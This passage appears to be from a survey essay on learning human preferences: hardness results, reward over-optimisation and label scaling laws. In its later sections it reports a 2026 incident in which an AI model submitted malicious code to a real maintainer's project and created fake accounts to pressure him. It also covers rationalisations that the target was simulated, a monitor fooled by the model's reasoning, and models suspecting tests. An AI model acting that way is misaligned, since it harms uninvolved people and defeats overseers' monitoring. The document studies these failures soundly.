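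The difficulty of separating people's wishes from their mistakes, by contrast, applies to everyone's behaviour. More observations don't help, but a language model might. Its training text contains many explanations of why people failed to get what they wanted, such as missing a ferry because they misread the timetable. These explanations contain the kind of assumption about wishes and mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner can't get from behaviour alone. A model that learns these assumptions will also learn any errors in them.

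In the table, a result is minor if real systems can usually avoid it, and serious if it can make them fail on ordinary tasks.

| Result | Natural? | Near-best easier? | Structure or prior helps? | Choosing questions helps? | Verdict and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking $n$ items takes about $n\log_2 n$ comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Already assumed | **Minor.** With ten known features, about 66 questions rank a catalogue of almost any size. |
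| Past choices may not reveal a person's weights (Ge and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | **Minor if the learner can ask.** Without noise, 72 chosen questions recover ten weights. |
| The best split of $L$ items takes $2^L-1$ numbers (Nisan and Segal) | Rarely | Partly | Yes | No | **Minor if values follow patterns.** Neural networks found good allocations in simulated auctions with 98 or more items. |
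| Explaining contradictory choices or several goals is NP-hard (Cherchye and colleagues; Blokpoel) | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | **Probably minor.** By assuming limited planning, SIPS identified 73–79% of human participants' goals. |
| Many rewards fit the same behaviour (Skalse and colleagues; Cao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in the same environment | Partly | Yes | **Serious if the learner can only watch and the environment changes.** Even then, four wind patterns were enough for Rolland and colleagues' agent to act well in a fifth. |
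| Estimating every reward that fits takes order $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ samples (Metelli and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Already assumed | **Minor for the person.** The billions of samples come from a simulator, and 2,000 observations cover the person's choices. |
| Any reward fits any behaviour if biases are unknown (Armstrong and Mindermann) | Yes | No | Yes | No | **Serious.** In experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong models of human choice led to large errors. |
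| Wide reward ranges take exponentially many labels | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | **Avoidable.** Chen and colleagues' bound is polynomial because they compare good responses with other good ones. |
| Training must find responses that the base model seldom writes (Foster and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | No | **Serious, but the cost is computing.** Training did not help Qwen3-8B with the hardest maths problems. |
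| Biased judgements in rare situations are costly to correct (Gaikwad) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | **Serious unless the learner can recognise them.** A perfect flag cuts 1.15 million comparisons to 115. |
| One vote per person hides how strongly people feel (Gölz and colleagues) | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | **Serious for pooled votes.** In the example with 20 destinations, more voters don't help. |
| Many agents need many bits to agree (Nayebi) | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No | **Minor.** The bound that covers every method is 4 megabytes for 1,000 agents and five objectives. |

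The second column assumes that nothing is searching for hard cases. Training can violate this assumption because it searches for responses with unusually high scores, some of which are high only because the reward model is wrong.

### Over-optimised reward models

Suppose the assistant writes several itineraries and books the one with the highest learned reward. The itineraries' true values to Ana follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward equals the true value except for one itinerary in 10,000, which describes wonderful hotels that have closed. A flaw in the learned reward gives such an itinerary a score of 10, but it is worth −5 to Ana.

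| Itineraries to choose from | Average true value of the one booked |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | −1.7 |

This is *over-optimisation*, in which pushing the learned reward higher makes the true reward worse. Labels can expose the flaw only if someone judges an itinerary that has it. A thousand random pairs have an 18% chance of including such an itinerary, while 50,000 pairs include about ten. Choosing the best of $N$ itineraries moves the policy from the base model by a KL divergence of roughly $\ln N$. The divergence that $M$ labels can safely support should therefore grow roughly as $\ln M$.

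Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a relation of this kind. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. After $M$ comparisons, and with a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve on the base model's average reward by more than

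$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The learner has no information about the others. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the average. With $m = 2pM$ and $p = 0.1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 10 million raises the limit only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

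Aouad and colleagues conclude that $K$ should grow like $\ln(pM)$. A smaller $K$ leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. This explains why, in an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, the true reward first rose like $\sqrt{K}$ and then fell.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The square-root law accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried, with and without noise in the labels. The experiment treated the large model's scores as the truth, so it measured the effect of having too few labels but did not test what happens when people systematically prefer the wrong response.

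### Rare situations and unreliable judgements

Random sampling can miss dangerous behaviour almost entirely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as severe. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, though the automated search may have missed cases, as an earlier Anthropic search did.

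Tests designed around a dangerous situation can reveal such behaviour much faster. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested several models on one cybersecurity challenge and found harmful actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were switched off, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

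Finding a bad action is not enough if the judge can't recognise that it is bad. Liu and colleagues required their annotators to check facts with a search engine and to have a language model run any code, rather than rely on unaided judgement.

A judge who relies on a model's own account of its actions is easy to mislead. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as acceptable. A person who labelled the same transcript without investigating further could make the same mistake, and more labels of that kind would only reinforce it.

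### Knowing what people want and acting on it

An assistance game defines the assistant's reward as the person's own, so the assistant can always use what it learns about the person to help her. Training a language model does not guarantee this.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines the worst case from the July tests. UK AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI reports that no harm resulted.

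Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the task in a simulator without internet access. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue the task and separately asked it about the attack.

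After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still carried on with the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often continued in situations where they said an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

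At first sight, learning preferences was not the obstacle. Almost everyone objects to attacks on uninvolved strangers. Mythos 5 could classify this attack as harmful and out of scope, so more labels training it to give that answer would have added little.

But asking about harm also draws attention to it. A model that answers correctly when asked may never reason about harm while working on a task. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

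The model's statements about the maintainer were also inconsistent. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. As the task went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 additions in the summary.

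A direct instruction had a much larger effect than the facts. When the researchers also told the model not to attack, in a section added to the summary, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. So part of the missing information may have been which preference should take priority, which a person can state in one line.

The training reward may also be a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning is sound. They call their evidence indirect, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the reward gave too much weight to finishing tasks and too little to avoiding harm, so it failed to capture what people want.

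In 100 other simulated challenges, Mythos 5 also tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. Newer Anthropic models almost never did, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested for alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. All the challenges concerned cybersecurity, so they don't show how often models ignore people's wishes in other work.

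The incident and its replays are good evidence that a model can describe what people want and still act against it. They are much weaker evidence that preference learning succeeded, because the reward that shaped the model's actions may still have been wrong.
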